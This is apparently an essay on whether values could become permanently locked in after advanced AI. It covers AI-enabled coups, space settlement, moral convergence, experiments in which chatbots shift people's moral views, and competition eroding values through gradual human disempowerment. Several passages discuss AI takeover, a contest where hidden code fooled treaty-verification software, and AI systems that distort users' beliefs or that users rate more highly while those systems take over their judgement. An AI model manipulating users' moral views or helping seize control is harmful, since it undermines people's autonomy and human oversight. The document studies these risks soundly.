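If people choose the preferences of the AI systems or children that succeed them, a society's values could outlast its members. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's idea that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, a society that designed its successors to agree with it would lose that source of progress, perhaps without noticing. It could avoid this by leaving some of its successors' moral views undetermined. A minority that raised its successors differently could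 also keep change possible, if it had some power.

### First claims on space

Settling space could fix who owns most of the resources that civilisation will ever have. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival. This might become possible surprisingly soon after AI begins to speed up research.

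If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, the first owners could keep them indefinitely. The most powerful groups at the time of settlement would get the most if systems went to whoever claimed them first, and the richest would if systems were auctioned. Owners could later trade or give away their systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the original one.

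Unlike a coup or a treaty, this route doesn't require anyone to seek permanence, because owners would only have to keep what they had. It fixes the distribution of resources but not what people do with them, so it locks in values only if the owners' values are also stable. It also depends on a guess that future warfare will keep favouring defenders. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until new weapons overcame them, and Hadshar says it isn't clear that the first group to reach space would have a lasting advantage.

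### How lock-in could happen without a decision

Lock-in could happen in steps, without anyone choosing a million years of stability all at once. MacAskill supposes that the leaders of a new world government can secure their power for only ten years. During those ten years they find ways to secure it for another twenty, and during those twenty, for another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each period is twice as long as the one before, the government passes a million years in its seventeenth period.

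Whether it gets that far depends on how the risk changes from one period to the next. If the government has a 10% chance of losing power in every period, it has only about a 17% chance of surviving all seventeen. But if the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, its chance of surviving is about 81%, however many periods follow. The leaders therefore have to make each extension safer than the last, even though each covers a longer time.

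A gradual lock-in is easier to start because, according to *AGI and Lock-in*, its founders can spread the cost over time, wait for better technology and postpone the decision about which values to preserve. They might begin by preventing wars and coups, then grow more confident about their values over centuries of reflection. The process could resemble a long reflection if everyone took part, but it could entrench a small group's views if that group held power.

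Leaders would have practical reasons to begin a lock-in. If AI systems think much faster than people, many wars and changes of power could happen within one human lifetime. Leaders who only wanted to stay safe and in office until they died might therefore need far more stable institutions than today's. Another reason is that widespread surveillance might help stop bioweapons. Once a society had these measures in place, making them last a hundred times longer might take little extra effort.

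A post-AGI society might also be rich enough for stability to appeal to people with very different values. Those who benefit less and less from extra resources could use some of them to secure stability without giving up much that they care about. Those whose values are linear in resources would want stability to make sure that most of the resources in space were used well.

The scope of a lock-in can grow too. A society might start by enforcing a few minimal moral rules and later add many more. MacAskill thinks the framers of the US Constitution might have caused a lock-in. Their liberal values have lasted over 250 years in modified form, and they could last much longer if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds those values into institutions that AI enforces.

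This makes the break-even calculation harder to apply. A ten-year extension might be worth having for the safety it brings, even if the people in power have little chance of holding near-optimal values. If they judge every extension this way, they may end up making their values permanent without ever asking whether those values are good enough for that. To avoid this, they would have to weigh how much each extension raises the chance of permanent lock-in against the safety it brings.

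### Whether lock-in is inevitable in the long run

Finnveden and colleagues argue that a fixed yearly chance of lock-in makes it almost certain in time. Their argument assumes that the society survives long enough, that it cannot leave a stable state once it has entered one, and that the yearly chance doesn't fall towards zero too quickly.

The last assumption matters most. If the yearly chance starts at one in a thousand but halves every century, the total chance of lock-in never exceeds about 18%. Davidson gives a reason to expect something like this for coups. He thinks the risk will be highest while AI is becoming powerful and could almost disappear once AI systems throughout government and the army are designed to maintain a balance of power.

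*AGI and Lock-in* anticipates this reply, arguing that if lock-ins that now seem possible ever become permanently very unlikely, some feature of society must already have become stable. Davidson's future fits this description, since its AI systems would prevent coups indefinitely unless most people wanted one. Counting such a future as stable makes the argument more convincing but weakens its conclusion. Some stability may be nearly inevitable in the long run, but it could be a lasting protection for democratic choice that fixes no particular values.

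The argument also does not imply that lock-in will happen soon. A yearly chance of one in a thousand would give only about a 7% chance by 2100. Expecting lock-in this century requires a reason to think the yearly chance is now unusually high.

### Estimates for this century

Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States within thirty years at about 10%, compared with about a 2% chance of a coup without AI. He bases this on rapid progress in AI, weak regulation of AI companies and weak limits on presidential power. The 10% figure is a rough guess about one country, and he didn't estimate how often such a coup would lead to lock-in. If half of such coups produced a globally dominant regime, and half of those regimes made their values permanent, the chance of lock-in by this route would be 2.5%.

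In a broader estimate, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. Variance measures how widely possible outcomes are spread around their average, so he is estimating how much this century's events will reduce uncertainty about the future's value.

MacAskill's estimate of a one-third fall in expected variance is compatible with a one-in-three chance of lock-in this century, but also with no chance of it. Suppose the future will be either excellent or worthless, with equal probability. Expected variance would fall by a third if this century had a one-in-three chance of settling which it will be. It would fall by about the same amount if this century were certain to move the chance of an excellent future from 50% to either 79% or 21%, without settling the outcome.

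The estimate also depends on the value function. An event that decides between achievement levels of 0.2 and 0.9 removes a lot of variance under a linear function, but almost none under the exponential function from the earlier examples, because that function places both futures close to the upper limit of value.

MacAskill presents the figure as his own view and supports it with a chain of judgements. He cites 2025 forecasts from the site Metaculus, which put the chance of AGI at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He thinks AGI will more likely than not cause explosive growth, and he expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than the others. He thinks somebody will probably try to entrench their power, because rulers have often tried before. For example, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

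Each step is open to doubt. Hadshar cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could perform all human tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations could be automated only by 2116. She also gives reasons why power might stay distributed. AI that improves AI might not give anyone a large lead, existing laws might be adequate, and people who feared that AI would turn on them might not dare to use it in a coup. Most powerful people would also lose if a rival took all the power, so they have a reason to stop one another. She still thinks extreme concentration of power is likely enough to be very worrying, but gives no probability.

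### Whether early effects wash out

Some sceptics think that nothing done today, except preventing extinction, will have a predictable effect on the distant future. History seems to support them, because civilisation has changed constantly and almost nothing has had the lasting effect that lock-in would require. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critique of MacAskill's book, disputes his claims that society is relatively plastic today, that people can shape its future values, and that history shows a pattern of early plasticity followed by rigidity.

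In his later essay, MacAskill relies less on that pattern. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. Past change is a poor guide if technology is about to remove its causes. This is a good reply to simple extrapolation from the past, but it makes his case depend on technologies that nobody has built yet.

He also questions the exception for extinction. He thinks that if humans died out, another species would more likely than not evolve and rebuild civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos. If both chances are one half, there is only a one in four chance that human extinction would leave the region empty. If the replacement civilisations would on average be as good as ours, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than it first appears.

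Sceptics who make an exception for AI takeover face a similar problem. An AI that took over would probably build its own civilisation, so calling the takeover bad for the long-term future means judging that civilisation worse than a human one. Someone willing to make that judgement has no obvious reason not to compare a future under American hegemony with one under Chinese hegemony.

This reply shows that the sceptics' position is less consistent than it looks, though they could make it consistent by giving up both exceptions. Lasting effects may also be unpredictable. If the framers of the US Constitution did set the course of the long-term future, they did so without knowing that AI would ever exist. People today know more about how their choices might last, but they may still be unable to tell which choices would make the future better.

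## Whether an open future would find better values

If people today can't tell which choices would improve the long-term future, they have a reason to wait, provided they or their successors will choose better later. In the earlier worked cases, near-optimal lock-in had a value of 0.9 and mistaken lock-in had a value of 0.01. If a century's delay raised the chance of near-optimal values from 20% to 30%, the expected value of lock-in under the linear view would rise from 0.19 to 0.28. If the chance stayed at 20%, the delay would not improve the bet.

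Later people would choose better only if they knew more about what is good and wanted to bring it about. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines whether most people with power would eventually do both, which it calls widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. If this were likely, even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing a mostly-great future, because he would work out what was good and come to want it. Forethought thinks this view is too optimistic, though a surprising number of people who read early drafts of the essay held it.

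### Reasons to expect better choices

Locking in the values that prevailed in Europe in 1700 would have made slavery and the legal subordination of women permanent. Views on both have since changed enormously, as have views on civil rights, democracy and sex. The World Values Survey has found that societies tend to move from traditional to secular values as they industrialise, and later put more weight on self-expression. Most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have looked strange 200 years ago. If these changes happened because people became better educated and wiser, there is reason to expect more of them.

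Many moral disagreements may also rest on factual ones. Two people with the same values can disagree about legalising euthanasia because they expect different consequences. Other disagreements may rest on mistakes in reasoning that people would admit once shown them. AI could help correct both kinds of error, and Forethought expects it eventually to reason about ethics better than any human. A person might then be able to run billions of simulations of their own reflection, each covering millions of years of thought. A decade with such tools could contain far more moral inquiry than all of history so far.

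### Why reflection might not bring agreement

People with very different moral views agree today that health, wealth and autonomy are good. But these things are useful for almost any purpose, so people may agree on them without agreeing on what ultimately matters. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure diseases. Once technology can make lives of any kind, they will disagree about which lives to create, since the first may want blissful beings with hardly any preferences.

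Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under intense pressure from the US government, reported a divine revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Many countries abolished slavery because Britain pressed them to.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Forethought compares them to walkers who set out from the same spot and are still close together after ten metres, but may be far apart after a hundred miles. If each person's reflection is a random walk, Forethought notes, the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection puts them ten times as far apart. The model assumes that nothing draws the walkers together. If good arguments pulled people even weakly towards the same views, the distance would eventually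 stop growing. The comparison shows how present agreement could mislead us, but not whether reflection really is a random walk.

Past moral change may have had causes that won't last. Liberal values might have spread because of who industrialised first and who won the Second World War. They might also have spread because they suited economies that depended on educated workers, and that advantage would disappear once AI did the work. Even if past change was real progress, much of it happened because mistreated people protested, went on strike and argued their case. Chickens can't do this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Developers could design digital minds that never complain, however badly they are treated.

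People may also discover what is good and do something else. Forethought gives the example of someone who wants to buy their partner a birthday present but suspects that, after years of ethical reflection, they could no longer justify the expense. Most people would buy the present anyway. Similarly, politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is wrong. A ruler could use a superintelligent adviser in the same way.

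Today's billionaires offer little evidence for the earlier suggestion that great wealth would turn people towards moral ends. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. However, they reinvest most of their income and could give it away later. Forethought estimates that philanthropy makes up perhaps 20–50% of what they spend.

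### What realism and anti-realism imply for waiting

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, waiting gives people time to discover these truths. Forethought thinks people's moral views are more likely to converge if realism is true. But it also expects that the correct view would seem very strange to most people, so they might not want to act on it.

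Philosophers disagree about whether believing that an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motivation to avoid it. If it does, people might avoid learning moral truths that would require large sacrifices, as some people avoid lectures about giving to charity. If it doesn't, a whole society could accept the correct view and ignore it. Either way, people could become much more likely to know what is good before they become much more likely to do it.

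Anti-realists deny that there are such truths. On one simple version, subjectivism, a future is better if you prefer it, or if an idealised version of you would prefer it after careful reflection. People would then easily care about what is good by their own standards, but they would have less reason to expect others to end up with the same standards.

Two people who both came to believe that only happiness matters would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. They would also have to choose how to reflect, including how much to trust their intuitions and how far to follow an argument away from their starting views. Forethought compares the hope that they would agree to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack. Even if all minds are drawn to pleasant experiences and avoid unpleasant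 ones, that wouldn't settle which experiences are best, because people also value sad films and exhausting exercise.

For a subjectivist, the value of waiting depends on who will make the later choice. Subjectivists who will choose for themselves can use the delay to correct their factual errors and find out what they really want. But if someone else will choose, that person's reflection may lead to values the subjectivist would dislike. A realist has more reason to trust strangers to choose later, because the same truths about value could persuade them all.

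Many people take a middle position, expecting humans to converge on values with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. Forethought argues that this is less plausible than it looks. Shared human preferences are too vague to single out a very narrow set of values, and anything that could, such as a decisive argument, would probably persuade other minds too.

This argument is strong only if few choices of values would be good enough. On an easygoing view that puts a low limit on value, people need only agree to build a decent society and avoid the worst abuses. The chance of choosing well may then already be high, so waiting might not raise it much. On a linear view, the chance is probably low, so there is far more to gain from learning, but later people would have to agree on much finer details.

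### Judging whether values have improved

Since people judge past values by present ones, the past almost always looks worse. Suppose a society answers 100 yes-or-no moral questions and reverses one answer, chosen at random, every decade. By today's answers, the society of a century ago was right about 91 of the questions on average, and the society of 500 years ago about 68. Its citizens would see steady progress towards their own views, even though every change was random.

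Today's condemnation of slavery does not by itself show that moral opinion tends to improve. The evidence is stronger if opinions changed for reasons we would trust even without knowing the outcome, such as correcting a factual mistake or listening to the people affected. Abolition meets this standard where the testimony of former slaves moved people, but not where a government only gave in to the British navy.

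Some changes also look like decline by widely held standards. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 people were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year. The claim that values are converging is also disputed. Forethought mentions an analysis, which it hasn't checked, that found Western countries had become more accepting of homosexuality, divorce and abortion over the past 40 years, while acceptance in Africa and Asia was stable or falling.

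People's impressions of moral change are also easy to alter. In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), participants first rated the present as morally worse than the world of 100 years ago. After talking with an AI system limited to 1930, they rated the present as slightly better, mainly because their ratings of the past fell.

### Feedback between people and AI

AI could speed up moral learning, but it could also reinforce what people already believe. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe a loop in which language models learn opinions from people, repeat them to people, then learn again from the people they have influenced. They predict that this loop will make opinion less diverse and entrench false beliefs. They call a belief locked in when it becomes dominant and persistent, but it need not last millions of years.

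In their mathematical model, users keep making noisy observations of an unknown quantity and also consult an AI adviser, whose answers combine everyone's current beliefs. Users don't realise that the adviser's answer already includes their own belief, so they count the same evidence twice. Let λ₁ be the weight the adviser gives each user's belief and λ₂ the weight each user gives the adviser's, where 1 means treating the other's belief as being as reliable as one's own. With 100 users, each round of consultation multiplies confidence in existing beliefs by 100 × λ₁ × λ₂. If this product is greater than 1, as it is when both weights are just above 0.1, confidence grows exponentially while each new observation adds only a fixed amount of evidence, so later evidence never fully corrects the early errors.

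The theorem shows that the shared belief will settle away from the truth, but not that it will be far from it. If users' early errors are independent, most of them will cancel out. Errors that nearly everyone shares at the start, such as the acceptance of slavery, would not cancel, and the loop could outweigh later evidence against them. The model also assumes there is a truth for people to observe, so applying it to values requires something like moral realism.

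Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a small language model played both 100 people and the adviser they consulted. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, opinions bunched near one end of the scale. But the simulated people received no new evidence, only the adviser's summary of their own views, so their agreement isn't surprising.

Language models may also be poor stand-ins for people. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 people in the UK who read Reddit comments on three topics. The models changed their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. They simulated people much better when given each person's real starting opinion than when they had to invent one. Pohl and colleagues warn that a simulation with many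 rounds can therefore drift from human behaviour even if it starts from real data.

For real-world evidence, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and picked out the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity is based on the size of the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts. It is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

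Over the year, the diversity of these value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. To rule out changes in who was using the site, the researchers also followed the most active 1% of users. The estimated effect of an update was negative on all six measures of diversity but statistically significant on only two. The main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

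Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The evidence is also limited because the messages show what people asked a chatbot about, which can change without any change in their values. Someone who began asking GPT-4 a narrower range of political questions would lower the measure even if their beliefs stayed the same.

Other evidence on diversity is mixed. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomised trials in which AI writing help made people's texts more alike and influenced the opinions they expressed. But *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) criticises a well-known claim that different language models give much the same answers. That claim relied partly on 25 models' metaphors about time, which fell into two main clusters. Nobody had measured how varied people's answers would be,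 so the result can't show that the models are unusually uniform. The mix of people and AI may also matter. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes story-writing experiments in which AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups balanced creativity and diversity better.

### Whether AI improves moral opinion

A loss of diversity would be less worrying if AI were moving people towards better views. The experiments so far suggest that it moves them wherever its designers choose. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with a chatbot that argued for either following fixed moral rules or producing the best overall consequences. Each group moved towards its chatbot's principles. Immediately afterwards, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their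 inclination to follow rules and by 0.98 in their inclination to weigh consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that a chatbot could make the same people stricter about some acts and more lenient about others. On a nine-point scale of immorality, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 where the chatbot tried to raise it and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 where the chatbot tried to lower it. Both changes lasted at least two weeks. The study had only 53 participants, and the chatbot nearly always argued towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift by chance anyway. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral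 one, so they may not have noticed its influence.

Bad moral advice can also persuade people. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people dilemmas in which a supposed AI system, actually a set of recordings, chose answers that most people reject. When it gave a sentence or two of philosophical reasoning, it swayed participants about as much as a unanimous group of six actors did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found in four larger tests that AI was more persuasive than skilled humans. So people who change their minds after talking to such a system may not have learned anything.

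There is a little evidence that AI can improve moral discussion. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), people in groups with a supportive AI teammate scored 0.86 on average for backing up their moral claims, compared with 0.76 in groups without AI. A contrarian AI made no difference. Better justification is closer to what the optimistic case needs, although people can also justify a mistaken view well.

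Some people ask AI to do their moral thinking for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for unclear reasons. Users rated these conversations higher than average, so companies that train AI on user approval may end up encouraging people to hand over their judgement.

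None of these studies lasted long enough to support strong conclusions about centuries. If the differences that Lyu and colleagues measured kept shrinking at the same rate, they would almost vanish within six months. But Teng and colleagues found no sign of fading, and people who use chatbots every day would keep being influenced in the same way. Short experiments can show that AI can change moral opinions, and in which direction, but not how people would respond over generations, when critics, rival AI systems and children with other ideas have had time to counter that influence.

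### How fast the chance of choosing well rises

The chance that a later society would choose well is roughly the chance that it knows what is good multiplied by the chance that, if it knows, those in power will act on that knowledge. Suppose that over a century the chance of knowing rises from 10% to 60%, while the chance of acting on that knowledge stays at 20%. The chance of choosing well then rises from 2% to 12%, and even perfect knowledge would raise it only to 20%.

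MacAskill's estimates suggest a low ceiling on how likely a great future is. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. Forethought reports that he later raised this to nearly 10% and then settled on 5–10%, partly because groups with different values might trade with one another. If no surviving future were worse than extinction, an average of 10% would put the chance of a mostly-great future at 20% at most, however long people waited. The estimate is one person's judgement and has changed about tenfold, so it shows how uncertain the ceiling is as much as where it lies.

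The chance probably doesn't rise by the same amount each year. Factual errors and obvious mistakes in reasoning are the easiest to correct, so most of the gain may come early, especially if AI makes inquiry much faster. Suppose the chance starts at 5%, has a ceiling of 30%, and closes half the remaining gap every 50 years. It would rise by about 0.35 percentage points a year at first, but only about 0.02 points a year after two centuries.

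No study has measured how fast values would improve in an open future, and the evidence doesn't establish that they would improve at all. They could barely improve if reflection leads people in different directions, and could get worse if AI advisers entrench shared mistakes. The most reasonable estimate is a modest improvement that slows with time, with a wide margin of error on both sides. How much people learn will depend less on the number of years than on whether they remain free to question their values and whether anyone with power listens to their conclusions.

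## Whether competition would erode values if nothing is locked in

People who find better values in an open future will still need resources to act on them. If nobody limits competition, resources may go to whoever grows fastest, and a group that spends on art, comfort or care for others has less to spend on growth. In value erosion, those who spend resources on what they value lose influence to rivals who spend only on growth and power. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi credits the political scientist Allan Dafoe with coining the term.

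The erosion argument for lock-in is that, without a singleton, competition will eventually determine what the future contains, so anyone who wants something else has to entrench it deliberately. The argument doesn't require much confidence in the values to be locked in, because they only have to be better than what competition would leave.

### Changes that nobody chooses

Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is farming, which produced more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming, although early farmers were sicker and less well nourished. Nobody at the time could have made this choice for humanity as a whole. Assadi grants in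 the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* that we have no memoirs from people who became farmers reluctantly, but he considers the account plausible.

Something similar could happen to digital minds. Assadi, citing Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) among other works, imagines minds that are easy to copy and edit and so evolve quickly to do their jobs better. They might become more focused, or more afraid of underperforming. In an extreme case Bostrom describes, they lose conscious experience because it doesn't help them compete. In another scenario, which Assadi takes from Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), settlers who want the resources of space for any purpose besides making more settlers gradually lose out to those who only reproduce and claim more territory.

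These changes could become permanent in two ways. If technology stops advancing, the practices that win at that level of technology may stay dominant indefinitely. Competition may also change what people want, so that a later generation that gains control of its future will choose by values competition has already shaped. An open future could therefore end in the unplanned lock-in that Hanson described in his reply to MacAskill.

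An evolutionary future could still be good. Natural selection can hit a narrow target without anyone aiming at it, and Forethought gives the example of flight, which evolved in animals more than once. But flight helps animals survive, and selection would produce a near-best future only if using resources well also helped people compete. Assadi accepts that the two may be somewhat connected, since today's world contains many good things and is largely a product of evolution, but he sees no reason to expect them to match perfectly.

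### How a small disadvantage adds up

Suppose a group that spends on its values grows more slowly than its rivals, and let d be the difference between their yearly growth rates. If the group starts with 90% of all resources, it has nine times as much as its rivals. After t years, this ratio falls to 9 × exp(−d × t). The group's share falls to half when the ratio reaches 1, which takes (ln 9)/d years, and to 1% when the ratio reaches 1/99, which takes (ln 891)/d years. The table covers two values of d and three starting shares. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured d.

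| Starting share | Years to half, d = 0.1% | Years to 1%, d = 0.1% | Years to half, d = 1% | Years to 1%, d = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,200 | 6,800 | 220 | 680 |
| 99% | 4,600 | 9,200 | 460 | 920 |
| 99.9% | 6,900 | 11,500 | 690 | 1,150 |

A larger head start helps little. Cutting the rivals' initial share from 1% to 0.1% delays the outcome by about 2,300 years if d is 0.1%, but by only about 230 years if d is 1%.

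In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Crawford (2024) models the spread of values with the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory and reaches the same result. A group's share x changes at the rate x × (f − f̄), where f is the group's own growth rate and f̄ is the average for the whole population. With only two groups, the rate is −d × x × (1 − x), where d is how much slower the group grows than the other. The group loses share slowly while it is dominant, and fastest when it holds half of the total.

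A group doesn't have to spend lavishly to end up with a growth disadvantage of 0.1% or 1%. Suppose a group that reinvests all its income grows by 3% a year, and that growth is proportional to the share reinvested. Spending a thirtieth of its income on what it values would then reduce its annual growth by 0.1 percentage points, and spending a third would reduce it by 1 percentage point.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that growth continues. If the slower group grew by 1% a year for 6,800 years, it would become more than 10^29 times its original size, but only about 10^22 star systems are within reach. Once every system has an owner, a group can grow only by taking resources from others or using its own more efficiently. How far values erode therefore depends on how long expansion lasts and whether slower groups can defend what they have when it ends.

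### Whether competitive pressure would return

Recent history seems to count against the idea that competition would erode values, because many practices survive even though they are bad for competitiveness. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and more energy would help their economies. Religions and constitutions also last for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage.

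Output now grows faster than population, so most people live far above subsistence and can act on preferences that don't help them compete. Hanson calls this period the "dreamtime". This freedom may be temporary. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi argues that technological progress must eventually slow, because the laws of nature probably allow only one best way to do most tasks. If the population kept growing after that, incomes could fall back towards subsistence.

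Whether the population would keep growing is unclear. Some people expect groups with many children, such as the Amish, to eventually make up most of humanity, but Assadi recommends a paper that disputes this. The case for continued growth is stronger for digital minds, because a few owners could make enormous numbers of copies without anyone else's consent.

Technology has also changed so quickly that a practice that gives its users an advantage at one level of technology has little time to spread before the next level arrives. If progress slows, selection will have more time to work. Two centuries of rapid change are therefore poor evidence about whether competition would erode values over the millennia that might follow.

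### Losing influence to AI

Erosion could begin much sooner if people become uncompetitive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people to function. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Most people can buy what they want because they earn wages. If AI does the work instead, most income will no longer go to workers, and governments funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to represent their citizens.

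Competition would speed up the shift of decisions and jobs from people to AI. A company that insists on human oversight may make slower and worse decisions than one that leaves them to AI. If so, its managers must give up oversight or lose their market to a company that already has. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes it harder to keep humans in those jobs. All of this could happen without AI seeking power or disobeying anyone, so Kulveit and colleagues think it isn't enough to align each system with its designers' intentions.

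They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich through shares or government payments but control an ever smaller part of the economy, which may end up mostly serving purposes that mean nothing to them. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out resistance. The account's feedback loops all make the problem worse, whereas real societies argue about new technology, organise against it and sometimes reject it. He uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval that people bring about because they expect AI to transform their lives. It could happen before AI does so. For example, voters who fear losing their jobs might stop companies from replacing them with AI.

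The objection works well against any forecast of smooth decline, but less well against the competitive mechanism. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Jedlička himself expects AI to spread at different speeds under different regimes. If one country restricts AI and its rivals don't, that country may become the slower-growing group in the calculation. Resistance would stop erosion only if it succeeded in every serious competitor, or if those who resisted could protect themselves from everyone else.

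### Three ways to stop the race

Assadi identifies three conditions that could each stop competition from deciding the future. These are a world government, strong coordination between several powers, and a defensive advantage so large that groups can safely ignore their competitors. He considers all three possible but doesn't think we can count on any of them.

A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted. Political units have grown from small bands to superpowers, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. One country might conquer the others if its economy grew much faster. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. But if that country outgrew the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain did, it would reach only about 75%,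 and several countries might accelerate together. Even a much richer country might not be able to conquer the others. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons give it far more influence than its economy would suggest. A world government could also break up after a million years, and competition would then resume while Earth still had most of its habitable future left.

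Strong coordination would let separate powers agree not to do things that competition would otherwise force them to do. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing without an outside authority. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered locations, drew lots for starting places and moved to the next location each day. Countries have also cooperated to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

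Agreement is harder when the parties hide their strength or expect each other to cheat. Treaties enforced by AI might help, but rivals would have to trust software they built together. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers tried to hide malicious code in a program for checking that a country was dismantling real nuclear weapons. The winning program changed the amount of data it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a weapon. Future AI systems might prove their good faith by showing each other their code, but if they resemble today's neural networks, that code may be almost as hard to interpret as a brain. Assadi thinks it is too early to be confident that technology will favour honesty over deception.

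With a strong defensive advantage, groups could keep their values without an agreement. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands could keep their way of life, however productive farming was elsewhere, until ships could reach them. Distance might protect groups in space in the same way, but nobody knows whether weapons will favour defence there. People would also have to give up some consumption for a very long time to claim a secure territory.

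If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions fail, then its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no defensive advantage)

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have already failed. Someone who gave each condition an even chance would have to put the probability at 12.5% or more. To get this lower bound below 1%, they would need to give each condition a chance of about 78%. The figures assume that neither extinction nor an AI takeover comes first. The actual probability could be higher, since a world government might have the power to limit competition and not use it.

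### Competing first and spending later

The growth calculation assumes that a group spends resources on its values throughout the race. A group could instead match its rivals' growth and spend on what it values once it is safe. Assadi credits Carl Shulman with the first argument of this kind that he knows of, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano with developing it. If the strategy works, d falls almost to zero.

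The idea that values could survive competition looks most promising in space. A spacecraft that will eventually build happy societies needs nearly the same engines, factories and navigation as one that will only build more spacecraft. If the extra instructions slowed the first spacecraft by one part in a trillion, then after ten billion light years it would be a hundredth of a light year behind, a distance light covers in less than four days. Because the universe is expanding, the race can't go on long enough for such a small gap to matter.

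Christiano also argues that selection favours patience. People who care about the distant future will save and invest while others consume, so they should gain influence over time. Crawford replies that fanatics are patient too. In one of his examples, people with good values and long horizons start at 1% of the population with a growth rate of 1.5, fanatics start at 0.2% with a rate of 1.8, and everyone else cares mainly about the near term and has a rate of 1. The good group's share rises to just over 20%, then falls as the fanatics take over.

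The result depends on the fanatics growing steadily. In another of Crawford's examples, ten fanatical groups take turns growing at a rate of 2 and grow at 0.8 the rest of the time, so each averages 0.92. A good group with a constant rate of 1.5 comes to outnumber them, even though one of them is always growing faster. Crawford doubts anyone can predict which pattern is more realistic. He also thinks careful people may hesitate to take drastic steps because they know they might be wrong about the consequences or their own values. Fanatics and people who care only about the near term may have no such doubts.

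Patient competition has another drawback for anyone who wants to keep the future open. A group that plans to spend on its values after thousands of years has to be sure it will still hold them, even though the values of AI systems might drift for internal reasons. It therefore has to lock in its own values, though it need not impose them on anyone else. A world of patient competitors could end up with many sets of permanent values and very little room for any of them to improve.

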